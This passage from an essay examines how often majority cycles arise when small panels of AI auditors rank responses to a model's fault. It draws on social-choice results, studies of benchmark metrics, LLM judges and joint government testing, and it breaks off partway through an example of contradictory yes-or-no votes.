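Narrow margins alone therefore don't make a cycle likely in a large electorate. Voters' errors would also have to line up, and with hundreds of voters they mostly cancel out. Errors cancel less in a panel of auditors because it is much smaller, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

### The voters were not auditors

The counts used different methods, but they all indicate that cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. Myers's polls show this most directly, and the spatial model helps explain why. There is the least evidence for groups as small as those in an audit. The smallest German survey had 179 participants and the smallest British contest had 350 voters, so of the large data sets, only Myers's includes many groups of a few dozen people or fewer.

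The voters also had a different task from auditors, who examine evidence about a fault and decide what to do about it. Nearly all the voters were citizens choosing politicians or members of an organisation choosing officers. Song reviews two partial exceptions. In a set of film ratings by Netflix customers, about 0.05% of three-way contests between films were cyclic, counting only contests with more than 350 raters. The other exception is the American Psychological Association, whose members rank candidates for its presidency. When Popov and colleagues resampled the ballots from 12 of its elections thousands of times, fewer than 0.3% of the samples contained a cycle. These voters were experts in psychology, but they were choosing a colleague for office.

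Voters have a familiar scale from left to right, and parties and campaigns help keep opinion arranged along it. Auditors might have a similar scale, from the most cautious response to the least. Or they might disagree about several things at once, as the three auditors in the first example did when they weighed speed, reliability and the burden on legitimate users. We cannot tell from these counts which is more common.

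## How likely is a cycle in a panel of three to fifteen auditors?

If three auditors rank three options and every profile of rankings is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. Each auditor can choose any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs one auditor with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and there are six ways to assign those rankings to three auditors. The opposite cycle needs ACB, CBA and BAC, which gives six more, so 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle.

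This is impartial culture, the model in which each voter picks a ranking at random. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, lists the chance of a Condorcet winner in larger panels. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the chance that no option beats all the others:

| Auditors | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
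| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| 13 | 8.1% | 16.2% | 23.2% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 16.4% | 23.5% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% |

Going from three auditors to 15 raises the three-option risk by about half, while adding a fourth option doubles it. The doubling is exact. With an odd panel, the comparisons among four options can form a straight order, a Condorcet winner above a cycle of three, a cycle of three above a Condorcet loser, or a circle through all four, which always contains two smaller cycles of three. Call the chances of the last three patterns *w*, *l* and *c*. Reversing every ranking turns a winner above a cycle into a loser below one, so under impartial culture *w* = *l*. Four options contain four triples, and if each triple is cyclic with probability *p*, the average number of cyclic triples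 is

4*p* = *w* + *l* + 2*c* = 2(*l* + *c*).

The panel therefore lacks a Condorcet winner with probability *l* + *c* = 2*p*. For three auditors, that is 2 × 1/18 = 1/9.

If coin tosses decided the three pairwise contests among three options, a cycle would occur a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. Random rankings produce cycles less often because, as Harrison-Trainor explains, each ballot is a single ordered list. An option that beats one rival is therefore more likely to beat the other.

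Panels with an even number of auditors look far worse in the published figures. With three options, Song gives 37.5% for four auditors, 31.6% for six and 25.8% for ten, but these figures include "semi-cycles", in which a tie completes the cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C, and C ties with A. With four auditors, ties account for the whole 37.5%. A majority of four is at least three votes, so a true cycle would need nine votes across its three pairs, and four auditors with consistent rankings can supply at most eight. Six auditors can produce a true cycle only if exactly two of them hold each of three circular rankings, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, and the chance of that is 0.4%. An even panel will need a rule for ties much more often than a rule for cycles.

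### Why these figures are not forecasts

Random rankings would describe auditors who had learned nothing from the evidence. Real auditors examine the same model, and some responses to a fault are plainly better than others. Suppose that each auditor is an independent draw from a wider group of experts, and that *p*(ABC) is the share of those experts who rank the options ABC. The chance of a cycle with three auditors and three options is then

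6 × (*p*(ABC) × *p*(BCA) × *p*(CAB) + *p*(ACB) × *p*(CBA) × *p*(BAC)).

If 80% of the experts rank the options ABC and the rest spread evenly over the other five rankings, the chance of a cycle is 0.8%. The chance is highest, at 22%, when the experts split equally among ABC, BCA and CAB.

Impartial culture is the worst case for cycles only when the panel is very large. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that with three options and an unlimited number of voters, no other population produces more cycles unless its own majority preferences are already cyclic. They also give a counterexample for smaller panels, in which slightly more than half of the experts rank the options ABC and slightly less than a quarter hold each of BCA and CAB. As a group, these experts prefer A to B and B to C by about three to one,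 but only slightly more than half prefer A to C. A small panel drawn from them can easily prefer C to A while still preferring A to B and B to C, which makes a cycle. The chance of this is about 19% with three auditors and 29% with five.

Close votes also raise the risk. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, studied large groups with random rankings in which every pairwise vote happens to be nearly tied. The chance of a cycle among three options then rises to a quarter, and the chance that four options have no Condorcet winner rises to a half. The effect is smaller in a panel of three. Of the 216 profiles, 102 split 2 to 1 on every comparison, and 12 of those (11.8%) are cycles.

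Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman's *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (2002) gives the closest thing to a realistic estimate for small panels. They drew 10,000 random samples of each group size from American, German and French national election surveys, each covering three parties or candidates. Groups of three from a 1976 German survey produced a cycle 2% of the time. About 3% of groups of five from a 1996 American survey had intransitive majorities, and the figure was below 1% for groups of 20. Among French respondents who called themselves communists, none of the 10,000 groups of three produced a cycle.

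These rates are lower than the benchmark, and they generally fall as the group grows, whereas the benchmark rises. The 2% and 3% for the smallest groups are still higher than the under 1% that Tideman and Plassmann found in large electorates. But the respondents were choosing among politicians, so cycles could be more or less common in a panel of auditors, depending on the pattern of its disagreements.

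### A ladder of strictness

Suppose the panel has four options, and everyone agrees on their order from least to most strict: keep the model in service, restrict it, suspend it, or withdraw it for good. An auditor's ranking is single-peaked on this order if, on each side of the auditor's favourite option, nearer options rank above farther ones. An auditor with such a ranking whose favourite is to restrict the model must prefer suspension to withdrawal, but may rank keeping it in service above, between or below those two.

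If all the rankings are single-peaked and the number of auditors is odd, there is always a Condorcet winner. Duncan Black, one of the founders of the formal study of committees, proved this in 1948. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, gives a general version of the proof, which is short in this case:

1. Line up the *n* auditors by their favourite rung, from the mildest to the strictest. The median auditor stands at position (*n* + 1)/2. Call this auditor's favourite M.
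2. Compare M with any stricter option. The median auditor prefers M. So does everyone earlier in the line, because M is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the stricter option. That makes at least (*n* + 1)/2 votes for M, which is a majority.
3. Compare M with any milder option. The median auditor and everyone later in the line prefer M, for the same reason, and they are also a majority.

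M therefore beats every other option. If five auditors' favourites are keep, restrict, restrict, suspend and withdraw, the panel restricts the model. The auditor who favours withdrawal could switch to suspension without changing the result, because only a move across the middle of the line can affect it. There is no cycle among the other options either. If we remove M, the rankings of the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of them beats the rest, and we can repeat this until every option is ranked.

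An even panel has two middle auditors. If two of four auditors favour keeping the model, one favours suspending it and one favours withdrawing it, the vote between keeping and suspending is a 2 to 2 tie. Restricting the model, which lies between those two options, also ties with each. No option beats any of these three, so the panel is deadlocked but has no cycle.

This is a strong condition. According to *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986), only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four options fit any given line. But a panel that fits no line often avoids a cycle anyway. In *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, Niemi (1969) calculated that three random rankings of three options fit no shared line 22.2% of the time, and that only a quarter of those profiles are cyclic. We can check this by counting. Three rankings fit no line only if each option is somebody's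 last choice. There are six ways to assign the last places, and each auditor can then order the other two options two ways, giving 6 × 8 = 48 profiles out of 216. Twelve of the 48 are cycles.

### Options that do not fit the ladder

Further testing is hard to place on the ladder. If the model stays in service during the tests, this option seems to belong between keeping the model and suspending it. Some auditors will see it as a compromise, but others may think it is the worst of the three options.

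| Auditor | Ranking | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | suspend, test, keep | The fault looks serious, and tests are at least better than doing nothing |
| 2 | test, keep, suspend | Nobody should suspend a model on the present evidence |
| 3 | keep, suspend, test | The fault is probably minor, but if it is not, users should not be exposed to it during months of tests |

Auditors 1 and 3 prefer suspending the model to testing it, auditors 1 and 2 prefer testing it to keeping it as it is, and auditors 2 and 3 prefer keeping it as it is to suspending it. The first two auditors' rankings fit the ladder, but auditor 3's does not, because it puts the middle option, testing, last.

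One such auditor can be enough to create a cycle even in a larger panel. An example in Feld and Grofman works for any odd number of voters. In a panel of 15, seven auditors could share auditor 1's ranking and seven could share auditor 2's, so 14 of the 15 would fit the ladder. Suspension would then beat testing by 8 to 7, testing would beat keeping the model by 14 to 1, and keeping it would beat suspension by 8 to 7.

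A single auditor who does not fit the ladder can cause a cycle only if the panel is split almost evenly, and an auditor with the opposite ranking can cancel that effect. Feld and Grofman note that two exactly opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, have no net effect on any comparison. After we cross out all such pairs, three options form a cycle only if the remaining rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC, and each makes up less than half of them. If two more auditors joined the panel of 15, both with the ranking test, suspend, keep, one of them would cancel auditor 3 and the cycle would disappear.

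Even without single-peaked preferences, an odd-sized panel cannot produce a cycle among three options if one of the three is never ranked first, or never ranked second. The cycles in the examples from Darlington and Felsenthal left out further testing because every voter ranked it either first or last.

Discussion may help auditors see the options in the same way. Deliberative Polls ask people for their preferences before and after they discuss an issue, and *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy* reports that participants' rankings were closer to single-peaked afterwards. The change was greater on issues that had received less attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement on what to do did not fully explain it. A panel might get the same benefit by settling what its options involve, such as whether the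 model stays in service during tests, before anyone submits a ranking.

### Three specialists who agree on the facts

A shared ladder is least likely when each fix works best against a different hazard. Imagine a panel with one specialist in biological misuse, one in cyber misuse and one in loss of control, meaning that the model acts against its operators' wishes. They are again choosing among filtering, limiting access and retraining, and they agree on how far each option would reduce each risk:

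| Option | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: filter | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B: limit access | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| C: retrain | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A filter may recognise a request about a dangerous pathogen fairly easily. It may have more trouble with cyber requests, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, so it matters more who is asking. Vetting users does little about loss of control, since the model would behave the same way for vetted users as for anyone else.

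Each specialist gives half the weight to their own field and a quarter to each of the others. For the biology specialist, the filter scores 60/2 + 20/4 + 40/4 = 45, limiting access scores 40 and retraining scores 35, which gives the ranking ABC. The same calculation gives BCA for the cyber specialist and CAB for the specialist in loss of control. These three rankings form the smallest cycle. The rankings stay the same even if each specialist weighs the other two fields equally and their own only slightly more.

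The cycle depends on the options being about equally good overall. If retraining reduced every risk by another 20 percentage points, all three specialists would put it first. Darlington likewise argues that differences in candidates' general excellence tend to prevent cycles, while differences over several issues tend to produce them.

A cycle can arise even when only two issues are at stake. Darlington places three candidates on a plane at (1, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 1), and three voters at (2, 2), (3, 6) and (7, 3). If each voter prefers the nearer candidate, the result is a cycle. The first voter is 4.12 units from the third candidate and 4.24 from the second, so a slight change in that voter's position could reverse the preference between them and break the cycle.

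Darlington also describes a city that must put a sewage plant in one of three equally large neighbourhoods arranged in a circle, where the smell from each site drifts into the next neighbourhood. If the residents rank the sites selfishly, the majority preferences form a cycle. Darlington calls such cycles "genuine" and assumes they need both several positions with no majority behind any of them and a circular pattern of second choices. Darlington considers the first reasonably common and the second quite rare, but has no data on either. A panel with one specialist for each hazard would often meet the first condition by design.

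### Error or real disagreement?

The specialists disagreed about which harms matter most. Auditors who care about the same harm can also produce a cycle if they estimate it with error, and a larger panel is a remedy for that kind of cycle.

Suppose the correct ranking is ABC, and each auditor independently has an 80% chance of reaching it and a 10% chance each of reaching BCA or CAB, the mistakes most likely to create a cycle. Three auditors then produce a cycle 4.8% of the time, and 15 auditors only 0.4%. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but experts divide equally among the three rankings. Three auditors then produce a cycle 22% of the time, five auditors 37%, and 15 auditors 74%, because a larger panel tends to reflect the even split more closely.

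*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a general theorem on the chance of a cycle. In its model, an adversary picks each voter's underlying view from a fixed set, and random noise then alters the votes. If no mixture of views in the set produces a majority cycle, even one that includes ties, the chance of a cycle shrinks exponentially as voters are added, whatever the adversary does. If some mixture does produce one, the adversary can keep the chance from approaching zero.

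Darlington proposes a way to tell error from disagreement when there are at least four options. If auditors differ only through independent errors, an auditor's choice between A and B should be unrelated to their choice between C and D. A correlation suggests that a difference in outlook affects both choices. For example, the auditors who would rather limit access than install a filter might also be those who would rather withdraw the model than suspend it.

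This test works well with 1,000 voters but has little power in a small panel. If five auditors split 3 to 2 on both questions, the same two people will be in the minority both times by chance in 1 case out of 10. If seven auditors split 4 to 3 both times, the same three people will be in the minority by chance in only 1 case out of 35, so a perfect match is more convincing. But if even one member of the minority changes between the questions, the match is no longer persuasive, because chance would produce one at least that good in 13 cases out of 35. Four options can also be divided into two pairs in three ways, which gives the panel three opportunities for a false alarm.

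Even a reliable correlation would not show that a cycle is likely, because auditors who differ only in how strict they are would produce a strong correlation and their rankings would still fit the ladder. It is more informative to ask each auditor to estimate how much every option reduces every risk, and to say how much weight they give each risk. If the estimates differ, the auditors can investigate the difference. If the estimates agree and the rankings don't, as with the three specialists, more tests are unlikely to help.

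### Auditors who make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the auditors are independent. Real auditors may run the same public tests, rely on logs from the same company or have trained in the same few organisations, and their errors will then tend to coincide. This also undermines Darlington's test, because two auditors who share a faulty method can err together on both questions and appear to share an outlook.

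Shared errors make cycles rarer. If two of three auditors copy their rankings from the same test results, they form a majority on every pair and a cycle is impossible. But shared errors do not make the panel more accurate. Suppose five independent auditors each have a 70% chance of correctly judging which of two options is safer. A majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If three of the five rely on the same data and always reach the same answer, those three decide the vote, and the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single auditor.

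Shared methods can also reduce the effective size of a panel without removing the risk of a cycle. Nine auditors who form three blocs of three, each with its own method, vote as a panel of three would. A panel should therefore count its separate bodies of evidence as well as its auditors, and it should not treat the absence of a cycle as a sign of quality. Auditors who hear one another's verdicts too early may also stop thinking independently. To avoid this, they can discuss what the options mean first and keep their rankings private until everyone has submitted one.

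### A clear majority may still be unrepresentative

Even independent auditors may not reflect the profession they come from. When Regenwetter and colleagues drew their samples, they also checked whether the sample's majority chose the same winner as the full survey:

| Survey | People in sample | Cycle or other intransitive result | Same winner as full survey | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
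| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 52% |
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| United States, 1996 | 20 | under 1% | 86% | 13% |
| French communists, 1988 | 3 | none | over 99% | under 1% |

A group of three Germans was about 26 times as likely to pick the wrong winner as to produce a cycle. The German respondents were deeply divided, and only 8% of them held the ranking that majority voting produced. Even samples of 2,000 picked the right winner only about 81% of the time. By contrast, 92% of the French communists ranked François Mitterrand above both of his rivals, so almost any three of them would pick the right winner. In all eight national surveys and the six French subgroups that Regenwetter and colleagues examined, a misleading majority was more likely than a cycle.

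The results probably make real audit panels look more reliable than they are, because the samples were random. Nobody picks auditors at random from all qualified experts, and a company that hires its own may prefer those whose approach it likes. A panel can detect a cycle by counting its votes, but it can only find out whether most other experts would reject its majority's view by asking more of them.

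## Have cycles been observed among evaluators of AI?

Researchers have found majority cycles among the metrics that benchmarks use to compare AI models, and circular preferences in individual AI judges. There is much less evidence about human evaluators. Most of the studies rank several models or answers, whereas an audit panel ranks possible responses to a fault in one model, so the cycle rates from these studies do not directly apply to audit panels.

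### Metrics as voters

A benchmark may score AI models on accuracy, speed and other qualities, and each of these metrics puts the models in an order. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated the metrics as voters and the models as options. Their main data come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, as run by HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each model. In formal logic, three metrics ranked three models as follows:

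| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

Faster and shorter answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The three models form the smallest possible cycle, with metrics in place of the three auditors.

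The cycle depends on giving every metric an equal vote, however small the difference it measures. GPT-3.5's output was only 0.17 bytes shorter than GPT-4's on average, but that difference counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy. An auditor would weigh the two against each other before ranking the models, while each metric measures only one quality.

Gordienko and colleagues searched all 57 subjects for such cycles and found at least one in 51. This does not mean that a vote among metrics usually ends in a cycle, because one cycle was enough to count a subject and the search tried many combinations in each. They took every set of three from their six metrics and looked for a cycle among any three of the 22 models. That makes 20 sets of metrics and 1,540 sets of models, or up to 30,800 combinations per subject. Even if only one combination in 10,000 were cyclic, the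 search would find about three cycles per subject on average. Metrics also abstained when two scores were nearly equal, so a single metric could sometimes decide a comparison.

The same paper has a more informative count. Gordienko and colleagues took 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics and checked every combination in every subject, which gave 198,702 profiles. The majority preferences were transitive in 93.7% of them, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The first figure is high partly because four of the six metrics in this count were slightly different ways of scoring accuracy. The results for sets of three metrics show how the number of models matters:

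| Models compared | Profiles with a cycle | Same, with random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 32.4% |
| 9 | 20.0% | 85.8% |

The choice of metrics matters even more. Three accuracy metrics never produced a cycle, and two accuracy metrics with one efficiency metric (time or length) produced one in only 0.06% of profiles. One accuracy metric with both efficiency metrics produced a cycle in 19%. Two nearly identical accuracy metrics make cycles rare because they form a majority on almost every pair, as do two auditors who copy their rankings from the same test results.

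Some of these cycles lie below a model that beats all the others, so they would not prevent a choice. With accuracy, time and length as the three voters, 16% of the profiles had no Condorcet winner. Gordienko and colleagues also examined PMLB and OpenML, two collections of tests for older kinds of machine-learning program. In PMLB, where the metrics were accuracy and two measures of robustness, only 3 of 63 datasets lacked a Condorcet winner among six programs. In OpenML, where the metrics were accuracy, training time and prediction time, 19 of 80 datasets lacked one among seven programs.

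For comparison, three random rankings have no Condorcet winner 20.2% of the time with six options and 23.9% with seven. The PMLB rate, 4.8%, is far below the random rate, while the OpenML rate, 23.8%, almost equals it. Accuracy and robustness are related, but accuracy and speed often conflict. A panel in which each auditor defends a different goal, like the three specialists in the earlier example, would probably resemble the OpenML case more closely.

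### A financial benchmark without a cycle

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, found no cycle. They asked four AI models to rate 253 answers that Japanese companies had given to investors' questions. The models rated how firmly each answer committed the company to doing something, on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment.

Chang and colleagues ran and scored this test in 45 ways, combining five wordings of the instructions, three settings for the randomness of the models' output, and three metrics. Each of the 45 resulting rankings counted as one vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the Condorcet winner, ahead of each rival in 67% to 82% of the rankings. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 by smaller majorities, and Gemini ranked above Qwen3 in 60%.

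This is weak evidence that cycles are rare. Four models form only four triples, compared with thousands for each MMLU subject, and even random rankings of four options have a Condorcet winner more than 80% of the time. The 45 voters were also not independent, because Chang and colleagues produced them by scoring only 15 versions of the test in three ways each. They suggest that a cycle may have been unlikely from the start because one model was clearly ahead and the other three were close together behind it. They do not think their result contradicts the studies that found cycles among larger and more varied sets of models.

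The study's more direct lesson for auditors is that the wording of a question can change the verdict. One set of instructions told the models to take the companies' words literally, and another told them to consider what such phrases usually mean in Japanese business. Depending on the model, the two versions led to the same label for only 70% to 83% of the answers. Two auditors could similarly disagree about a fault because they define it differently, in which case they can settle the matter by agreeing on a definition.

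### Single AI judges

Developers often use one AI model to judge the answers of others. Several studies have found that a single judge of this kind can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They selected four triples of models and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge every pair in both orders, because AI judges often favour an answer for its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on between 21% and 23% in all four triples, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

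The contradictions largely cancelled out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole benchmark, they found no cycle in any of the 1,140 triples formed by 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they asked about each pair only once, with the answers in random order. They averaged the strength of the judge's preferences rather than counting votes, but the result still supports asking an AI judge each question more than once and in both orders.

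Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *ELSPR*, 67.96% "non-transitivity" for Qwen2.5-Max, a large Chinese model. This is the share of answers that belong to some circular group, which can be far larger than the share of triples that are circular. Each of their test questions had answers from seven models. Suppose a judge ranks the seven answers in a consistent order, except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one reversed verdict out of 21 makes 5 of the 35 triples circular, or 14%. But it also links all seven answers in a single circle, so the measure rises from 0% to 100%.

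Yu and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Such a tie can complete a circle, so their measure includes the semi-cycles that make even-sized panels look bad.

They then trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without the verdicts that had caused the cycles. Removing those verdicts made the judge considerably more consistent, lowering the measure from 64.3% to 50.5% on average, but its agreement with human annotators barely changed, from 66.5% to 67.1%.

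### Ranking cases by urgency

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) has the task closest to an auditor's. Three small open models were asked which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. Auditors might rank hazards by urgency in a similar way, although these models were ranking people and each worked alone.

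Pokharel and colleagues measured consistency with a coefficient from 1940,

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*max,

where *T* is the number of circular triples and *T*max is the largest number possible. When there are many cases, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, so the circular share is roughly (1 − *ζ*)/4. The coefficients ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, which means that between 2% and 5% of triples were circular. That is small next to the 25% from coin tosses, but 30 patients form 4,060 triples, so a rate of 3% would mean about 120 contradictions.

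A judge that rarely contradicts itself can still give different rankings on different runs. On the records of homeless families, about 3.3% of the Llama model's triples were circular, compared with 5.2% of the Qwen model's. But when Pokharel and colleagues ran each judge twice, on different random selections of pairs, the two Llama rankings disagreed on 6.0% of pairs and the two Qwen rankings on only 3.5%. The researchers recommend checking both kinds of consistency. For auditors who submit ranked lists, only the second check is useful, since a ranked list cannot contain a cycle.

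The boundary between one judge and a panel is also less clear for an AI model than for a person. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), one model's circular choices may come from a mixture of several coherent orderings, with a different one behind each answer. A single model asked many times can then behave like a divided panel, and its cycles come from pooling the answers. Asking it to reconsider one comparison would not settle the matter, because the next answer might follow another ordering. Requesting several complete rankings in separate sessions and checking whether they fall into groups would be more useful.

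### Several AI judges together

Far fewer studies concern cycles among several AI judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines the verdicts of multiple judges and estimates how reliable each one is. It notes that earlier methods for handling circular comparisons relied on a single judge. We therefore cannot use the rates from Xu, Yu and Pokharel to estimate how often a panel of AI judges, each with a consistent ranking, would produce a majority cycle.

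A bigger worry with such panels may be that their members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on questions with known answers. It estimated that if each judge were right about 68% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the nine would be right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items.

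The average correlation between the judges was 0.391. By a standard formula for correlated measurements, nine such votes carry about as much information as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The paper compares this shortfall with the prediction of Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns the accuracy of majorities and has nothing to do with his cycles. It does bear on audits of a single model, though. If an audit panel used several AI judges to assess a fault, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

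### Human raters

People who rate AI answers often disagree, but the usual data are not enough to tell whether their majority preferences form a cycle. A test for cycles needs at least three answers to the same question and enough raters who have compared all of them. The human judgments in AlpacaEval are a typical example of the usual data. Yu and colleagues describe a set of about 650 questions, each with two candidate answers and judgments from four annotators, and cite a 65.7% rate of agreement between annotators.

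Safety ratings often have the same limitation. If raters label each answer safe or unsafe, the labels show how divided the raters are but not which of several unsafe answers is worst. Red-teamers produce lists of successful attacks, which are useful evidence about a fault but contain no ranking of remedies. Two red-teamers could find the same attack and disagree about whether to filter requests or retrain the model.

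Some researchers now design evaluation methods that allow for cycles. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, point out that raters typically see only a few of the competing systems for any given task, so the group's preference on the remaining pairs has to be estimated. They use a constructed example with three raters to show how people with consistent preferences can form a circular majority. Condorcet had already shown that such cycles are possible, and the example doesn't show how often real raters produce them.

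### Why many random answers almost guarantee a cycle

One mathematical result appears to settle the question for human raters. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if at least three people rank *n* answers under a certain random model, the chance of at least one cycle is no lower than

1 − e^(−poly(*n*)),

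where poly(*n*) is a positive polynomial in *n*. The chance therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This matters for AI training because the usual method gives every answer a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce a circular preference.

A short argument shows why this happens when three people rank the answers entirely at random:

1. Divide the *n* answers into separate groups of three, which gives about *n*/3 groups.
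2. Each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, the 5.6% from the earlier calculation. The groups share no answers, so their results are independent.
3. The chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore (17/18)^(*n*/3). With 300 answers, that is about 0.3%.

The actual chance of avoiding a cycle is much lower, because this argument omits all triples that mix answers from different groups. With only nine options, three random rankings produce a cycle 85.8% of the time, as the table of metrics shows.

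Liu and colleagues also cover rankings that aren't purely random, using the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. A rater picks the first-place answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place the same way from the remaining answers, and so on. Better answers have larger weights, so they tend to rank higher. Impartial culture is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

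They also prove that, if the weights stay within fixed limits, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers (*n*) grows, because even a clear favourite eventually has so many rivals that one of them probably beats it. With three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it.

These results assume that every rater ranks all the answers without ties and draws that ranking independently from the same set of weights. These assumptions exclude a shared scale, such as the scale of strictness that prevents cycles in an odd-sized panel. The metrics in HELM also fit the assumptions poorly, since they produced cycles among nine models in 20% of profiles, not the predicted 85.8%.

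An audit panel would also have a short list of options. The theorem applies as the list grows without limit, and it includes cycles among options that nobody would choose. For a choice among four responses to one fault, the small-panel probabilities are a better guide. The theorem is still a good reason not to pad the list with minor variants of the same remedy.

### Institutes that tested the same model

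Joint testing by government institutes comes closer to a real audit panel. In late 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports described what each model could do in areas such as biology, hacking and software development. They did not rank possible responses to the findings, so there were no preferences from which to count a majority.

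Two institutes are too few for a majority cycle, but three could produce one. In November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1, but it compared test methods, and again the institutes did not rank courses of action. The test could show that two teams measured the same ability differently, a disagreement that more testing can resolve, but not whether they would have agreed on a remedy given the same results.

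To find out, each institute would have to rank the same list of responses before hearing the others' views. Each exercise would produce only one profile. If panels of three produced cycles among three options as often as random rankings do, 18 exercises would produce one cycle on average, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 53.

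## Would pass-or-fail votes or severity scores avoid the problem?

Neither a single pass-or-fail vote nor a set of scores can produce a cycle. But the results of pass-or-fail votes on related questions can contradict one another, and scoring can rank an option above one that most auditors prefer.

### One vote between two options

There is a strong argument for majority rule when a panel has only two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set out as follows:

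- Universal domain: the rule gives a result (pass, fail or a tie) for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: every vote has equal weight, whoever casts it.
- Neutrality: if all the auditors switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if one auditor moves towards the winning side, that side still wins, and if the vote was tied, one such move breaks the tie.

Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, give a short proof. Suppose that a rule meets all four conditions.

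1. By anonymity, only the numbers of votes for pass, votes for fail and abstentions matter.
2. If pass and fail have equal numbers, the result must be a tie. If the rule chose pass, neutrality would require it to choose fail once everyone switched sides, but the numbers would be the same as before.
3. If pass has more votes, turn the surplus votes into abstentions, which makes a tie. Then turn them back one at a time. The first breaks the tie in favour of pass, and the others keep pass ahead.

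A safety panel might reasonably reject neutrality, since wrongly clearing a model and wrongly failing it can have very different consequences. The EU's scientific panel already departs from neutrality by treating a 30 to 30 split as a decision against issuing an alert.

May's theorem also does not cover accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem does, but its simplest form assumes independent errors, and the AI judges' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were not independent.

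With more than two options, a simple vote may have no winner. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in institutional settings, took a strict majority vote among three AI specialists that each recommended an action. This generally led to less needless escalation than having another AI model combine the recommendations. But when all three specialists recommended different actions, none had a majority, and the researchers left the case unresolved. A panel could instead hold a separate pass-or-fail vote on each option, but might approve several options or none.

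### Yes-or-no votes that contradict one another

Auditors may prefer to break a hard question into simpler ones. Suppose a panel agrees that a risk is unacceptable if the model can do serious harm and its safeguards can be bypassed, and not otherwise. Three auditors vote on all three statements:

| Auditor | The model can do serious harm | Its safeguards can be bypassed | The risk is unacceptable |
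|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
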